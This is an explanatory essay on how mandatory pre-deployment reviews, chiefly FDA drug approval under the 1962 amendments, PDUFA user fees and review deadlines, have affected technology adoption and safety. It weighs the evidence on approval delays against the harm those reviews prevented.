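# How Mandatory Pre-Deployment Review Has Affected Technology Adoption

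## What is a mandatory pre-deployment review, and how is its effect measured?

A mandatory pre-deployment review is an assessment that the law requires before anyone may use or sell a new product, build a project or switch on a system. Governments require such reviews for drugs, medical devices, industrial chemicals, telecommunications services, roads and power lines, the processing of personal data and, in some countries, software that employers use to monitor staff. Some proposals would extend these reviews to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

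*Approval Regulation and the Endogenous Provision of Confidence* (Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, 2009), a mathematical study of how approval works, describes a regulator with two powers. It can veto a product's entry to the market or withdraw the product later, and it can require the firm to run experiments before entry. Many entry rules include a veto, but required testing ties the decision to evidence and produces information that doctors, patients and other buyers can use. Drug approval includes both powers in full, while some other reviews include much weaker versions.

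### Four features of a review

Reviews differ in who carries them out. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) judges new drugs and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) judges new chemicals. Under EU and UK law, an organisation that plans high-risk processing of personal data must first assess the risks itself in a written data protection impact assessment (DPIA). Under German codetermination, the reviewer is a works council, an elected body of employees whose consent the employer needs for certain workplace changes.

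The trigger is the rule that decides which products must go through review. Some triggers cover a whole category, such as all new drugs. Others depend on a product's risk, which the firm often judges itself. Category triggers are easy to apply but also cover harmless products. Risk triggers are more precise, but firms can more easily avoid review by arguing that their product is low-risk.

The review window is the fixed period set aside for a review. The actual review time can differ from it. For example, the trade publication Manufacturing Dive reports that EPA reviews of new chemicals have overrun their 90-day window.

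The default on expiry is what happens if the review window closes without a decision. Under silent approval the product may go ahead, and under affirmative approval it must keep waiting. Five regimes compare as follows.

| Review | Who reviews | Trigger | Review window | Default on expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug approval (US) | FDA | Any new drug | 180 days, longer by agreement | Keep waiting |
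| Chemical notification (US) | EPA | New substance, or significant new use of an old one | 90 days | Keep waiting (before 2016: go ahead) |
| Environmental review (US) | The federal agency responsible for the project or permit | Major federal action that may significantly affect the environment | One or two years, by depth of review | Keep waiting |
| DPIA (EU, UK) | The organisation in control of the data | Processing likely to pose a high risk to people | None, unless a high risk remains and the regulator must advise | Go ahead once the assessment is complete, unless a high risk remains |
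| Codetermination (Germany) | Works council | Technology able to monitor employees | None | Wait for agreement or a conciliation board's ruling |

The default deserves the most attention of the four because it determines who bears the burden when an agency is slow. *Statutory Hammers* (Lipton, 2026) uses "hammer" for a strong default rule that takes effect when an agency has not acted in time. US drug law had one under the 1938 act, which let an application take effect after 60 days unless the FDA intervened. Congress replaced this in 1962 with a duty to decide, according to the FDA's own history of the period. The U.S. Code's *New drugs* section now bars the sale of any new drug without an approval in force, and gives the agency 180 days to either approve the application or offer the applicant a hearing.

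Chemicals law followed half a century later. Before 2016 a manufacturer had to give 90 days' notice, but under the U.S. Code (2011), production did not depend on any finding by the EPA. Congress then required a safety determination for every new chemical before it reaches the market, which the EPA (2016) said "changed the fundamental nature" of its review. At a Senate hearing on draft amendments, Senator Alex Padilla objected that new chemicals could be approved merely because an understaffed EPA had missed a deadline. *Senate Committee Examines Draft TSCA Legislation, Focusing on New Chemical Review*, a legal commentary on JD Supra, found no such route in the draft outside one special "stewardship" pathway. Aidala and Hansen (2026), in *The “Blue Tsunami” Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters*, thought substantive changes were unlikely before the current Congress ends.

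Silent approval survives mainly where a mistake would do little harm. Knowsley Council's *Tacit consent explained*, a notice from an English local authority, tells applicants that they may treat an application as approved if the decision is late, except where public safety, public health, animal welfare or the environment is at stake. The Netherlands Enterprise Agency's *Automatic issue of permits when government decides too late* describes a similar Dutch rule. For environmental decisions, one set of national rules in the European e-Justice Portal's *Other relevant rules on appeals, remedies and access to justice* instead treats silence as a refusal, which gives the applicant a decision to challenge. Another set, also on the European e-Justice Portal, leaves the application pending and makes the authority pay the applicant a penalty for each further day. The daily penalty puts pressure on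 the agency without letting an unexamined product through, which neither silent nor affirmative approval does alone.

### Wrongful approval and wrongful delay

A reviewer can approve a harmful product (wrongful approval, or a Type I error) or hold back a beneficial one (wrongful delay, or a Type II error). *Regulatory Errors with Endogenous Agendas* (Carpenter and Ting, 2007) counts both delay and outright rejection as Type II errors. Including delay makes sense because, in the model of a cautious, learning regulator in *Protection without Capture* (Carpenter, 2004), a good product may wait a long time but is eventually approved, so excess caution does harm through delay.

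The harm from a wrongful approval is much easier to see than the harm from a delay. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, an essay by critics of the agency, gives the example of a child who needs treatment. If a new drug kills him, reporters interview his parents and Congress questions the officials, but if he dies while a drug that would have cured him is still under review, his parents and doctors probably never learn that it existed. The essay also quotes Henry Miller, a former FDA official whose team was ready to recommend approval of recombinant human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but refused to sign because a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong.

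One anecdote from a declared critic cannot show how often this happens, and the incentive is weaker where patients organise, as the essay concedes in the case of AIDS. But deaths from wrongful approval are easier to see than deaths from wrongful delay, which affects the quality of the evidence as well as the behaviour of officials. Carpenter and Ting compare two well-known cases. Merck withdrew the painkiller Vioxx in 2004 after a trial found that patients taking it had heart attacks and strokes at twice the rate of the control group. David Graham, an FDA epidemiologist, estimated that it caused 27,000 to 55,000 deaths between 1999 and 2003. The standard example of wrongful delay is beta-blockers, heart drugs that reached American patients late. The physician William Wardell estimated that the delay caused more than 10,000 deaths a year, but Carpenter and Ting note that he used no rigorous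 statistical method and that they knew of no replication. As late as 2010, Sun and Philipson presented *Cost of Caution* as the first attempt to price the years of life that patients lose to lengthy review.

The critics also argue that wrongful delay is more harmful than wrongful approval, because complaints and lawsuits lead to the correction of a wrongful approval, whereas nobody complains about a good drug they have never heard of. Vioxx is a difficult case for this argument. It left the market only after about five years, and if Graham's estimate is anywhere near right, that was very late. How much review is worth doing before deployment therefore depends heavily on how quickly harm comes to light once a product is in use.

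In principle a regulator can weigh the two errors on a single scale:

expected loss = P(bad) × P(approve | bad) × harm done + P(good) × P(hold back | good) × benefit lost

A stricter standard reduces the expected harm from approving bad products but increases the expected harm from rejecting good ones. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* calculates this tradeoff for clinical trials, weighing the two harms with US data on the burden of disease. The usual threshold allows a 2.5% chance that an ineffective drug will pass its trial. For pancreatic cancer, which is nearly always fatal and for which the study assumes no existing therapy, the threshold that minimises expected loss is 27.9%. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it is below 2.5%. These results depend on how the study weighs harm, but they make it hard to call an agency too strict or too lax across everything it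 reviews.

### How review lowers and raises adoption

The most obvious way review lowers adoption is by making users wait. The delay also costs the developer money, on top of the direct cost of tests, paperwork and fees. In *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty*, Stern (2017) estimated that a delay of 7.2 months adds more than 7% to the total cost of bringing a new high-risk medical device to market. Uncertainty is a separate burden, because a firm whose review could take anywhere from six months to three years cannot plan production and hiring around a known date.

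A project that would pay for itself after a short, predictable review may not be worth starting if the review is long or erratic, and small firms with little cash are the most likely to drop out. Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs and Opportunities of Medical Tech Regulation*, citing Stern's work, reports that smaller device makers are less likely to be the first to introduce a new kind of device.

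Review can also raise adoption, most obviously by keeping out products that would disappoint users. When the FDA re-examined the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962 on evidence of safety alone, it judged about a third of them ineffective. Review can improve products too, because firms that expect scrutiny have reason to test earlier and fix the problems they find. The FDA's history credits the 1962 law with prompting many companies to set up rigorous research programmes for the first time, though the agency wrote that history for an anniversary and has an interest in presenting its achievements favourably.

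The least obvious way review affects adoption is through buyers' trust. In the model by Carpenter, Grimmer and Lomazoff, the regulator requires a higher standard than the firm would choose, so the firm runs more experiments. The results narrow the range of quality buyers might encounter. Buyers then purchase more and switch more readily to better products, even if average quality has hardly changed. The model leaves out many of the costs of review, as its authors point out, so it shows that review can increase use, but not that it does so on balance.

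Evidence on medical devices is mixed. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared Europe with the United States, which requires more testing. They found signs that buyers learned something valuable from the extra testing, and estimated that the American rules came close to the best available balance while Europe would gain from testing more. The Cato Institute's *Regulating the Innovators*, a summary of work by the economist Parker Rogers, concludes instead that deregulating devices can speed innovation and even improve safety. Both findings could hold, since the right amount of testing may differ between devices, but together they rule out assuming that more review always reduces adoption or always increases it.

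### Why the effect is hard to measure

Comparing how long approved products spent in review with how they later fared does not measure the effect of review, for two reasons that Carpenter and Ting's model explains.

Suppose a product's quality is its chance of succeeding in a trial. A firm privately knows whether its product is strong, with prior evidence equivalent to 3 successes in 10 trials (0.30), or weak, with evidence equivalent to 2 in 10 (0.20). The regulator doesn't know which it is and wants an expected quality of at least 0.32, so neither product qualifies without further testing. One successful trial raises the strong product to 4/11, or 0.36, but the weak one only to 3/11, or 0.27. The weak product needs a second success to qualify, at 4/12, or 0.33. (The numbers are illustrative, chosen to satisfy the model's conditions.) A firm with a strong product can therefore submit after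 one success, while a firm with a weak one must pay for another trial, submit as if its product were strong, or give up.

The first difficulty in measuring the effect of review is that lists of approvals and rejections omit products that firms gave up on, and nobody records the projects that firms never began because they expected to face review. Some of these were bad products that review rightly deterred, and others would have been useful. A study that starts from submitted applications can't count either kind. Researchers can fill part of this gap by studying earlier decisions, as Anna Chorniy and colleagues did in the work behind the Mercatus Center's *Pharmaceutical Development and the Approval Process*, which examines how expected FDA review times affect drug companies' research decisions.

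The other difficulty is that review time depends on the product, because reviewers spend longer on whatever worries them. If they spend six months on safe drugs and eighteen on risky ones, the slowly reviewed drugs may well cause more harm after approval, and a naive comparison would make long reviews appear to make drugs dangerous. The opposite bias is also possible, since an agency may approve a toxic drug quickly for patients who are already dying, which would make fast reviews appear harmful. Carpenter's learning regulator also responds to political pressure, so well-organised patients may get quicker decisions for reasons unrelated to the drug's quality.

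Good studies of review look for cases where something other than a product's merits changed how much review it received. For example, Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications submitted between 1977 and 2000 and found that reviews shortened by 3.3 months for every 100 staff the FDA added. A drug submitted in a well-staffed year therefore gets a faster review even if it is no safer.

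One way to measure a review's effect is to compare products before and after a change in law, preferably alongside similar products that the change did not affect. Rogers's work on device deregulation uses such changes. But laws seldom change in isolation. The 1962 drug amendments, for example, followed the thalidomide disaster, in which a sedative caused severe birth defects, and the disaster by itself could have made doctors and companies more careful.

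Comparisons across countries, like Grennan and Town's, let researchers observe the same product under two sets of rules at once. But countries also differ in prices, incomes and medical habits. Regulators in a strict country may also learn from a lenient one whose patients used the product first, which makes strict rules look less harmful than they would be if every country adopted them.

The third approach compares cases just either side of a rule's cutoff, such as projects slightly above and below the size that triggers review, or decisions made shortly before and after a deadline. These cases should be much alike, so a sharp difference in outcomes probably comes from the rule, provided nobody chooses which side a case falls on. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, found that FDA decisions pile up just before the agency's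 deadlines, and developers can shrink a project to stay under a threshold. Such clustering makes the simple comparison unreliable, but it is also direct evidence that the rule has changed behaviour.

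## What did drug approval delays cost, and what harm did they prevent?

Economists have measured the effects of drug approval for longer than those of any other pre-deployment review, and most of their work starts from the thalidomide disaster. Doctors in Germany and Australia first traced the birth defects to the drug. Most American families escaped because Frances Kelsey, an FDA reviewer, refused to clear it despite heavy pressure from the industry. But companies could still hand out unapproved drugs for experimental use, and at least ten American babies had defects as a result. The Cato Institute (2024), a persistent critic of the FDA, argues that reviewers had no reason to suspect this danger from the data available at the time. If so, delay protected American patients, because the drug was still off the market when the evidence arrived from countries that had allowed it.

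### The 1962 amendments and the fall in new drugs

Congress responded to the thalidomide disaster with the Kefauver-Harris Amendments of 1962. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) describes four changes. Companies now had to prove that a drug worked as well as that it was safe. They had to submit animal results and a testing plan before trying a drug on people. The FDA gained control over advertising claims, and drugs were no longer approved automatically if it did not object within 60 days. The 1938 law already covered safety, so the control over human testing addressed the disaster most directly. The efficacy requirement had less to do with thalidomide, but it greatly increased the amount of testing.

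Companies launched 233 new chemical entities (compounds that nobody had sold before) in the United States between 1957 and 1961, 93 in the next five years, and 76 in the five years after that.

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much of this fall the law had caused. Using data from 1948 to 1962, he fitted an equation that predicted the number of new drugs from the earlier size of the market, measured by, for example, prescriptions outside hospitals and spending on doctors' services. For the years after 1962, the equation predicted about 41 new drugs a year, but companies launched only about 16. Peltzman attributed the whole gap, about 25 drugs a year or 60% of the predicted number, to the amendments.

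A missing drug is a loss only if it would have worked, so Peltzman checked whether the amendments had mainly kept out useless drugs. *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) summarises his findings. Drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective took a slightly larger share of sales after the amendments than before, and new drugs as a group held on to their sales no better once the FDA was certifying that they worked. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost consumers about as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all prescriptions.

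Peltzman's view of the older drugs is hard to reconcile with the FDA's re-examination, which found about a third of them ineffective. His experts judged fewer than 10% of new compounds ineffective. The two groups assessed different lists of drugs, and some of the disagreement must come from what each required as proof. Sales figures provide a rough check. The new drugs of 1957 to 1961 took 20% of the market, or about 0.09% each, while those of 1967 to 1971 took 5.5%, or about 0.07% each. If the 1962 law had mostly removed drugs that doctors found worthless, the average new drug should have sold better afterward, but it did not.

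### Rival explanations

Peltzman's equation omits the supply of scientific ideas, so a decline in new drugs after 1962 counts as an effect of the law even if something other than regulation caused it. This flaw matters more than the quality of the lost drugs.

Several such causes are plausible. Alexander Schmidt, an FDA commissioner in the 1970s, argued that the easy discoveries of the 1950s had run out, and pointed to falling numbers of new drugs in England, France and Germany. A scientist at the drug company Eli Lilly thought better toxicology would have led firms to run more safety tests even without a law. The economist Stanley Lebergott blamed the thalidomide disaster itself, and thought the number of adventurous new drugs would have dropped even "if the entire FDA staff had gone fishing" for a couple of years.

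To separate these causes from regulation, Grabowski and colleagues compared how many new drugs the American and British industries produced per dollar of research. A shortage of scientific ideas should affect companies in both countries, but British rules were much looser. Productivity fell in both countries, and it fell further in the United States. From this comparison, Grabowski and Vernon estimate in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs* that tighter regulation by itself roughly doubled the cost of a new American drug. By one contemporary estimate, development costs rose nearly tenfold between 1962 and 1972, from $1.2 million to $11.5 million per drug. If both figures are roughly right, regulation was a major cause of the increase, but other causes together mattered more.

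The extra cost also affected companies unevenly. The number of companies launching at least one new drug dropped from 51 in 1957–61 to 23 in 1967–71. The four largest firms' share of sales of new drugs doubled to almost 49%, although their share of all drug sales stayed at about 26%. Grabowski and Vernon suggest that large multinational firms could better afford the testing and could earn money abroad while they waited for American approval.

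Mulligan studied generic drugs to separate the cost of a barrier to entry from the value of proving that a drug works. Generics are copies of drugs whose patents have expired, so doctors already know what they do. A 1984 law gave the FDA 180 days to decide on a generic but set no penalty for lateness, and by 2015 the median approval took 42 months. The wait was expensive for patients because the price of a generic was only 6% below the brand's when one had been approved, but 48% below when two had.

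After Congress and the FDA made it easier for generic drugs to enter the market in 2017, generic approvals rose from 54 a month to 73. Mulligan estimated that between 2012 and 2020 the benefits of extra competition outweighed the weaker incentive to invent new drugs, for a net gain of about 1% of what a drug earns before its patent expires. This supports Peltzman's claim that slow entry is costly, but it can't be used to estimate how many ineffective new drugs the efficacy rule kept out, because generics copy drugs that have already been approved.

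### The drug lag

Some of the drugs missing from Peltzman's American count were on sale in other countries. The time between a drug's availability in one country and its approval in another is called the drug lag. William Wardell, who made the beta-blocker estimate, did the most to publicise it. He compared the drugs on sale in Britain and the United States, one area of medicine at a time. The difference was greatest for heart disease, the main cause of death in the United States. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* reports that the FDA approved no new drug for high blood pressure from 1963 to 1973, while new ones kept appearing in Britain.

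American companies also increasingly launched and tested their drugs abroad first. Two-thirds of the American-discovered drugs that reached Britain in 1960–62 had gone on sale in the United States first. Of those that reached Britain in 1972–74, nearly two-thirds reached American patients later or had not reached them at all. In 1974, fifteen large American firms tested about half of their new compounds abroad first, whereas before 1966 they had run almost all of their first tests at home. US law also barred companies from exporting drugs that the FDA had not cleared, which gave them a reason to build factories overseas.

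Kenneth Kaitin and colleagues later repeated the comparison for 1977 to 1987. Britain got new drugs earlier than the United States in every area of medicine, by 5.1 years for respiratory drugs and 2.9 years for cancer drugs. Olson (2009) reports in *PDUFA and Initial U.S. Drug Launches* that Britain's lead across all new drugs was 27.7 months.

Review time explains only part of a gap of this kind. A company may also apply late because it needs more trials, fears American lawsuits or faces a rival that already dominates the market. But FDA reviews averaged about 31 months in the 1980s and early 1990s, long enough to account for much of the lag.

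The lag also prevented some harm. John Abraham and Courtney Davis compared safety withdrawals from 1971 to 1992 and found that the FDA had delayed or blocked risky drugs that reached the British market (cited in Olson 2013, *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag*). Studies that count only months of delay omit this benefit.

The cost of a year's delay varies enormously from one drug to another. In *A Re-examination of the Costs of Medical R&D*, Philipson, Sun and colleagues estimated the effect of launching three successful treatments a year earlier. They counted companies' profits and the value to patients, which is what patients would pay for longer life minus what they actually spend. The only patients who lose from a delay are those who fall ill before the later launch date, and they lose most when the disease kills quickly.

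| Treatment, launched one year earlier | Gain to patients | Gain to companies |
|---|---|---|
| Combination therapy for HIV | $19 billion | $4 billion |
| Herceptin, for breast cancer | $8 billion | $1 billion |
| Rituxan, for non-Hodgkin's lymphoma | $310 million | $330 million |

Research savings were at most $33 million in each case, so the usual measure, the cost of delay to developers, leaves out nearly all of the loss. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, funded the work, and the authors chose drugs already known to be successful. Regulators, however, have to set rules before they know which drugs will help patients, as HIV therapies did, and which will harm them, as thalidomide did.

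### User fees and review times

The AIDS epidemic turned the drug lag into a political problem. Activists pressed the FDA to move faster, the agency set up special programmes for AIDS drugs, and other patient groups and the industry then asked for the same treatment. In 1992 Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), under which companies pay the FDA fees that it uses to hire more reviewers. The Heritage Foundation's *The Prescription Drug User Fee Act* puts the application fee at $100,000 in 1993 and $1.84 million by 2012. Congress required the fees to add to the agency's ordinary budget instead of replacing it.

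In return, the FDA accepted goals, which its commissioner set out in a letter to Congress. It would approve or reject 90% of priority applications, which are for drugs that improve on existing treatments, within six months, and 90% of standard applications within twelve. It would also clear its backlog within two years. The FDA was under pressure to meet the goals because the law lasted only five years, and the agency had to show results before Congress would renew the fees. Congress renewed them in 1997, and the standard goal fell to ten months.

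The Tufts Center for the Study of Drug Development credited the fees with a 51% drop in average approval times between 1993 and 2000. The law probably caused only part of that drop. The FDA was already approving AIDS drugs faster before it collected any fees, and the political pressure behind that change would probably have shortened some other reviews without a new law.

Carpenter, Chernew and Smith found that every 100 extra staff cut review times by 3.3 months. Their data begin fifteen years before the fees, so the link between staffing and speed does not depend on PDUFA's deadlines. At that rate, a fall of ten months would take about 300 extra staff, and the fees are responsible only for the part due to the staff they funded.

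Extra funding does not always speed up review. Congress introduced similar user fees for generic drugs in 2012, but the median approval time rose from 32 months to 42 over the next three years. Mulligan's explanation is that faster review of new drugs pleased manufacturers, patients and the agency, whereas faster approval of generics takes revenue from companies whose patents have expired.

Companies also responded by launching more drugs first in the United States. The number of new chemical entities they launched there first rose from 44 in 1982–1992 to 156 in 1993–2003, while the number launched first in the European Union fell from 260 to 151. Olson estimated that quicker reviews raised the likelihood of a first American launch by 14%. Other changes that came with the law, such as shorter development times, raised it by a further 27% to 31%.

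### Counting life-years

In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) tried to measure the benefit and harm of this speed in the same unit. Their calculation has four steps.

1. They used review times and US sales to estimate how much more people bought, and how much more companies earned, because drugs arrived sooner.
2. They priced the gain at $7 billion to $11 billion for companies and $7 billion to $20 billion for patients. The range for patients depends on how much power companies have to set prices while a patent lasts.
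3. They converted the total, $14 billion to $31 billion, into years of life. The published result is 140,000 to 310,000 life-years, which implies a value of $100,000 for each. (An earlier version of the paper had 180,000 as the lower figure.)
4. They estimated the life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the first two user-fee laws and later withdrew for safety reasons. The result was about 56,000.

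They called their estimate of the loss an extreme upper bound because they attributed every withdrawal to the law and assumed that the withdrawn drugs helped nobody. Even so, the estimated gains were 2.5 to 5.5 times the losses.

The life-year gains were calculated by dividing sums of money by $100,000, not by counting people who lived longer, and part of that money is company profit. If only the patients' share counts, $7 billion to $20 billion becomes 70,000 to 200,000 life-years, and the lower figure is not far above 56,000. *Eliminating the U.S. drug lag* adds that the method infers patients' benefit from what they buy, although insurers pay much of the bill. People buy more of a drug when someone else is paying, so the method overstates the benefit.

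A bigger problem with the figure for losses is that its upper bound may be too low. The calculation took deaths from the FDA's database of adverse reactions, which relies on reports from doctors, patients and companies and misses most reactions. That source gave 1,349 deaths for Vioxx. David Graham used the medical records of patients who took the drug to estimate 27,000 to 55,000 deaths, 20 to 40 times as many.

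The calculation assumed that each person who died this way lost 16.2 years of life. Graham's range would then amount to about 440,000 to 890,000 life-years lost to one drug, more than the highest estimate of the total gain from faster review.

This does not settle the case against PDUFA, because a slower review might have approved Vioxx anyway. On these figures, the gains disappear if faster review was responsible for somewhere between a sixth and seven-tenths of the Vioxx deaths, depending on which ends of the two ranges one uses. Sandra Kweder, an FDA official, objected that Graham's estimate of deaths came from a model full of assumptions. Some patients also benefited from Vioxx. In Kellogg Insight's *Balancing Medical Risks with Financial Needs*, the economist Craig Garthwaite asks whether it should be available to patients once its costs and benefits are properly weighed.

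PDUFA's net effect was thus probably positive if Vioxx would have reached the market anyway, and probably negative if a longer review would have stopped it. Any average over a few hundred approvals will be this sensitive to single cases, since one widely used bad drug can outweigh years of good decisions.

### Did faster review make drugs less safe?

Researchers can also compare many drugs to see whether those with shorter reviews caused more problems after approval. Olson found in a 2008 study that, after accounting for review time and the characteristics of each drug, approval in the user-fee period made no further detectable difference to reported adverse reactions. If PDUFA did any harm, then, it did so through faster reviews.

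Her 2013 study counts reports of serious reactions to drugs approved between 1990 and 2004, during each drug's first two years on the American market. Longer FDA reviews were associated with fewer reported deaths in one version of the analysis, but the link was weak. The clearer results concern where a drug went on sale first.

Drugs that had spent longer on foreign markets before American approval caused fewer problems in the United States, probably because foreign patients had already revealed the side effects. If so, part of the safety that Americans gained from the drug lag came from patients elsewhere facing the risks first.

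Drugs that companies launched first in the United States also had fewer serious reactions than those launched first abroad, which Olson called surprising. She suggests that companies bring their strongest applications to the FDA first. The pattern held for novel and less novel drugs alike, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that companies were launching safer imitations of existing drugs there. In a separate 2008 study, Henry Grabowski and Richard Wang had found no reliable difference for drugs launched first abroad. Olson points out that their test did not account for the length of the lag, so it could have combined two opposing effects.

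All of this work relies on the same voluntary reports that understated the deaths from Vioxx. Those reports are more useful for comparing drugs than for counting deaths, as long as doctors report problems with each drug at about the same rate. A more serious limit is that the FDA releases no information about drugs it turned down, so the studies can show whether approved drugs became riskier but can't measure the harm that the FDA prevented by refusing the rest.

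### Strictness that varies with the disease

Earlier HIV therapy was worth about 36 times as much as earlier Rituxan, which makes it hard to justify one level of caution for every drug. Let p be the chance that a drug works, B the benefit if it does and H the harm if it doesn't. Approval does more good than harm when p × B > (1 − p) × H, or equivalently when p > H ÷ (B + H). If the possible benefit is ten times the possible harm, approval makes sense once the chance of success passes 1 in 11, or about 9%. If benefit and harm are equal, the chance must be above 50%.

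Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat apply the same reasoning to clinical trials in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, which is why their best approval threshold for pancreatic cancer is lenient. A useless drug does little harm to a dying patient who has no other treatment, and a useful one may help a great deal. With Vioxx, by contrast, other drugs already treated arthritis pain, so waiting for more evidence would have harmed patients comparatively little.

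The FDA already varies its approach to some extent. It sets a shorter review goal for priority drugs than for standard ones. Its accelerated approval route lets a company rely on an early sign of benefit instead of showing that patients live longer. The agency can also restrict a drug's use. The multiple sclerosis drug Tysabri came off the market and later returned, and doctors may now prescribe it only to patients who enrol in a risk-management programme.

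The argument for varying strictness is sound, but setting the numbers is hard. Someone has to estimate the benefit and harm for each disease before the trial begins, and companies and patient groups will both press for generous estimates.

### COVID-19 vaccines and rolling review

Regulators can shorten the wait for an urgent product by relaxing the standard of proof or by starting their review earlier. In a rolling review, the company submits each part of its research as soon as it is ready, and the agency begins work on it straight away. In an ordinary review, the company finishes all its research before submitting everything together.

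Suppose a company has its laboratory data in month 3, early human trials in month 6, manufacturing records in month 8 and a large trial in month 10. One team needs two months to review each part. If the team waits for the full file, it starts in month 10 and finishes in month 18. If it reviews each part as it arrives, it finishes in month 12. The team does eight months of work either way, but the public gets the product six months sooner with the second approach.

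The European Medicines Agency used rolling review for COVID-19 vaccines in 2020. In the United States, Moderna settled the genetic sequence for its vaccine on 13 January and gave the first human dose on 16 March. That month, the trade association for drug companies called 12 to 18 months a best case. The FDA authorised Pfizer's vaccine for emergency use on 11 December and Moderna's on 18 December, just over eleven months after Moderna settled the sequence.

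Manufacturing also had to overlap with the trials. The government's $20 billion Operation Warp Speed paid companies to make doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and by the end of December they had made and distributed at least 14 million. With this approach, reviewers spend time on products that fail their last trial, and the government pays for doses it may have to throw away, so rolling review suits products for which a month of delay is very harmful.

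Mulligan estimated the cost of a six-month delay in COVID vaccines in two ways. The simpler method multiplies half a year by 500,000 COVID deaths a year, a vaccine effectiveness of 90% and $2.1 million per death, which gives $0.47 trillion. (He started from $9.8 million for an average American life and reduced it because most of those who died were old or ill.) The other method also counts the work, schooling and ordinary life that people give up while they wait for a vaccine. It gives a total between $0.68 trillion and $2.05 trillion, depending on how much activity the vaccine restores.

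Mulligan's figures are the costs of withholding a vaccine that works, calculated after trials had shown that it did. In the autumn of 2020 the FDA did not yet have those results, and approving a vaccine that failed could have damaged public trust in other vaccines. The figures therefore strongly support reviewing evidence quickly, but give much weaker support for approving a vaccine without it.

He also notes that while people waited for a decision, schools closed and patients put off treatment for other serious illnesses, and nobody had to prove that either measure was safe or effective. Some school districts would not reopen until teachers were vaccinated, so every month of review also prolonged those closures.

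## What happens when reviewers work to a deadline?

The user-fee law gave the FDA deadlines and more staff. Extra staff let an agency do the same work sooner, but a deadline may lead it to do less work if the date arrives before reviewers have settled their doubts.

Carpenter and colleagues define a deadline as a target time combined with a penalty for missing it. For the FDA, the penalty was the possible loss of tens of millions of dollars in fees. The agency's goals were based only on the share of applications decided on time, so deciding an application that was already late did not help meet them. Reviewers therefore had a much stronger reason to finish in the last weeks before the deadline than just after it.

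### Approvals bunch before the deadline

To test whether decisions followed these incentives, Carpenter and colleagues studied 1,034 new drugs approved between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated how likely the FDA was to approve a drug that was still waiting, adjusting for staff numbers and the year of submission. After the FDA adopted a six-month goal for priority drugs, it was about 17 times as likely to approve one in its sixth month of review as it had been before the goal. It was also about twice as likely to approve one in its fourth month and about 1.5 times as likely in its eighth.

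The goal for standard drugs is a better test because Congress cut it from twelve months to ten in 1997. After the change, the relative likelihood of approval dropped from 11.7 to 3.8 in month 12 and rose from 0.4 to 7.8 in month 10. Nothing about the drugs would explain why the peak moved by exactly two months, so the deadline almost certainly caused it.

The analysis leaves out drugs that the FDA did not approve, so it would miss wrongful delays. A deadline could increase these as well as wrongful approvals, because reviewers who run short of time can also turn an application down. Doing so often just returns the work to the company and carries much less risk to the agency's reputation than approving it would.

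### The dispute over safety

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first evidence on safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs that the FDA approved in the two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. Of the drugs approved just before a deadline, 14% later had a severe safety problem, compared with 3% of the others. A severe problem meant withdrawal from the market or a "black box", the most prominent warning on a drug's label.

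*News Briefs*, a digest for clinicians, lists Vioxx among the drugs approved at the deadline, along with its competitor Bextra, the diabetes drug Rezulin and the cholesterol drug Baycol. All four later left the market. Vioxx matters most because the net effect of the user-fee law depends heavily on whether a longer review would have stopped it. Its approval at the deadline makes it somewhat more likely that a longer review would have done so, but a few more months with the same trial data might not have revealed the heart risk.

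The FDA objected that the study's data contained errors. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, Carpenter admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings, but said the FDA's own records had missed many others. He released his data. In the corrected figures, 15% of the 88 drugs approved near a deadline had severe problems, compared with 5% of the 226 others.

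Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. A gap that size is unlikely to be due to chance, but it would no longer be statistically significant if three or four of the 13 did not belong in that group. Disagreement over a handful of warning labels could therefore change the result.

*News Briefs* reports that drugs approved at the deadline had worse records than those approved earlier or later. Hurried reviews explain this pattern better than difficult drugs do. Reviewers spend longer on drugs that worry them, so the drugs left at the deadline may be the difficult ones. But if difficulty alone explained the pattern, drugs that missed the deadline should have had the worst records.

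The larger study, from 2012, compared each of 337 drugs with others for the same disease, adjusting for novelty, priority status, year of submission and the company's experience. Drugs approved in the two months before a deadline had 3.3 times the odds of a later black-box warning and 6.9 times the odds of a safety withdrawal. The FDA and manufacturers also issued about 70% more safety alerts about these drugs. The link with companies discontinuing a dosage form was weaker and could have been due to chance.

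The large ratios are very imprecise because withdrawals are rare. Based on the published standard errors, the true ratio could plausibly lie between 1.2 and 9 for black-box warnings and between 1.5 and 32 for withdrawals. Carpenter and colleagues matched each near-deadline drug with similar drugs approved at other times, and report that none of their checks produced a significant result in the opposite direction. But matching only helps with differences that the researchers could observe.

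They suspect that the harm comes from the last stage of review, when the FDA consults outside advisers and writes the label that tells doctors how to use the drug safely. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee than earlier drugs. The evidence on committees is weaker for drugs approved right at the deadline, because the difference was significant in only one of two analyses. If this explanation is correct, these drugs might have been approved even without a deadline, but with better warnings.

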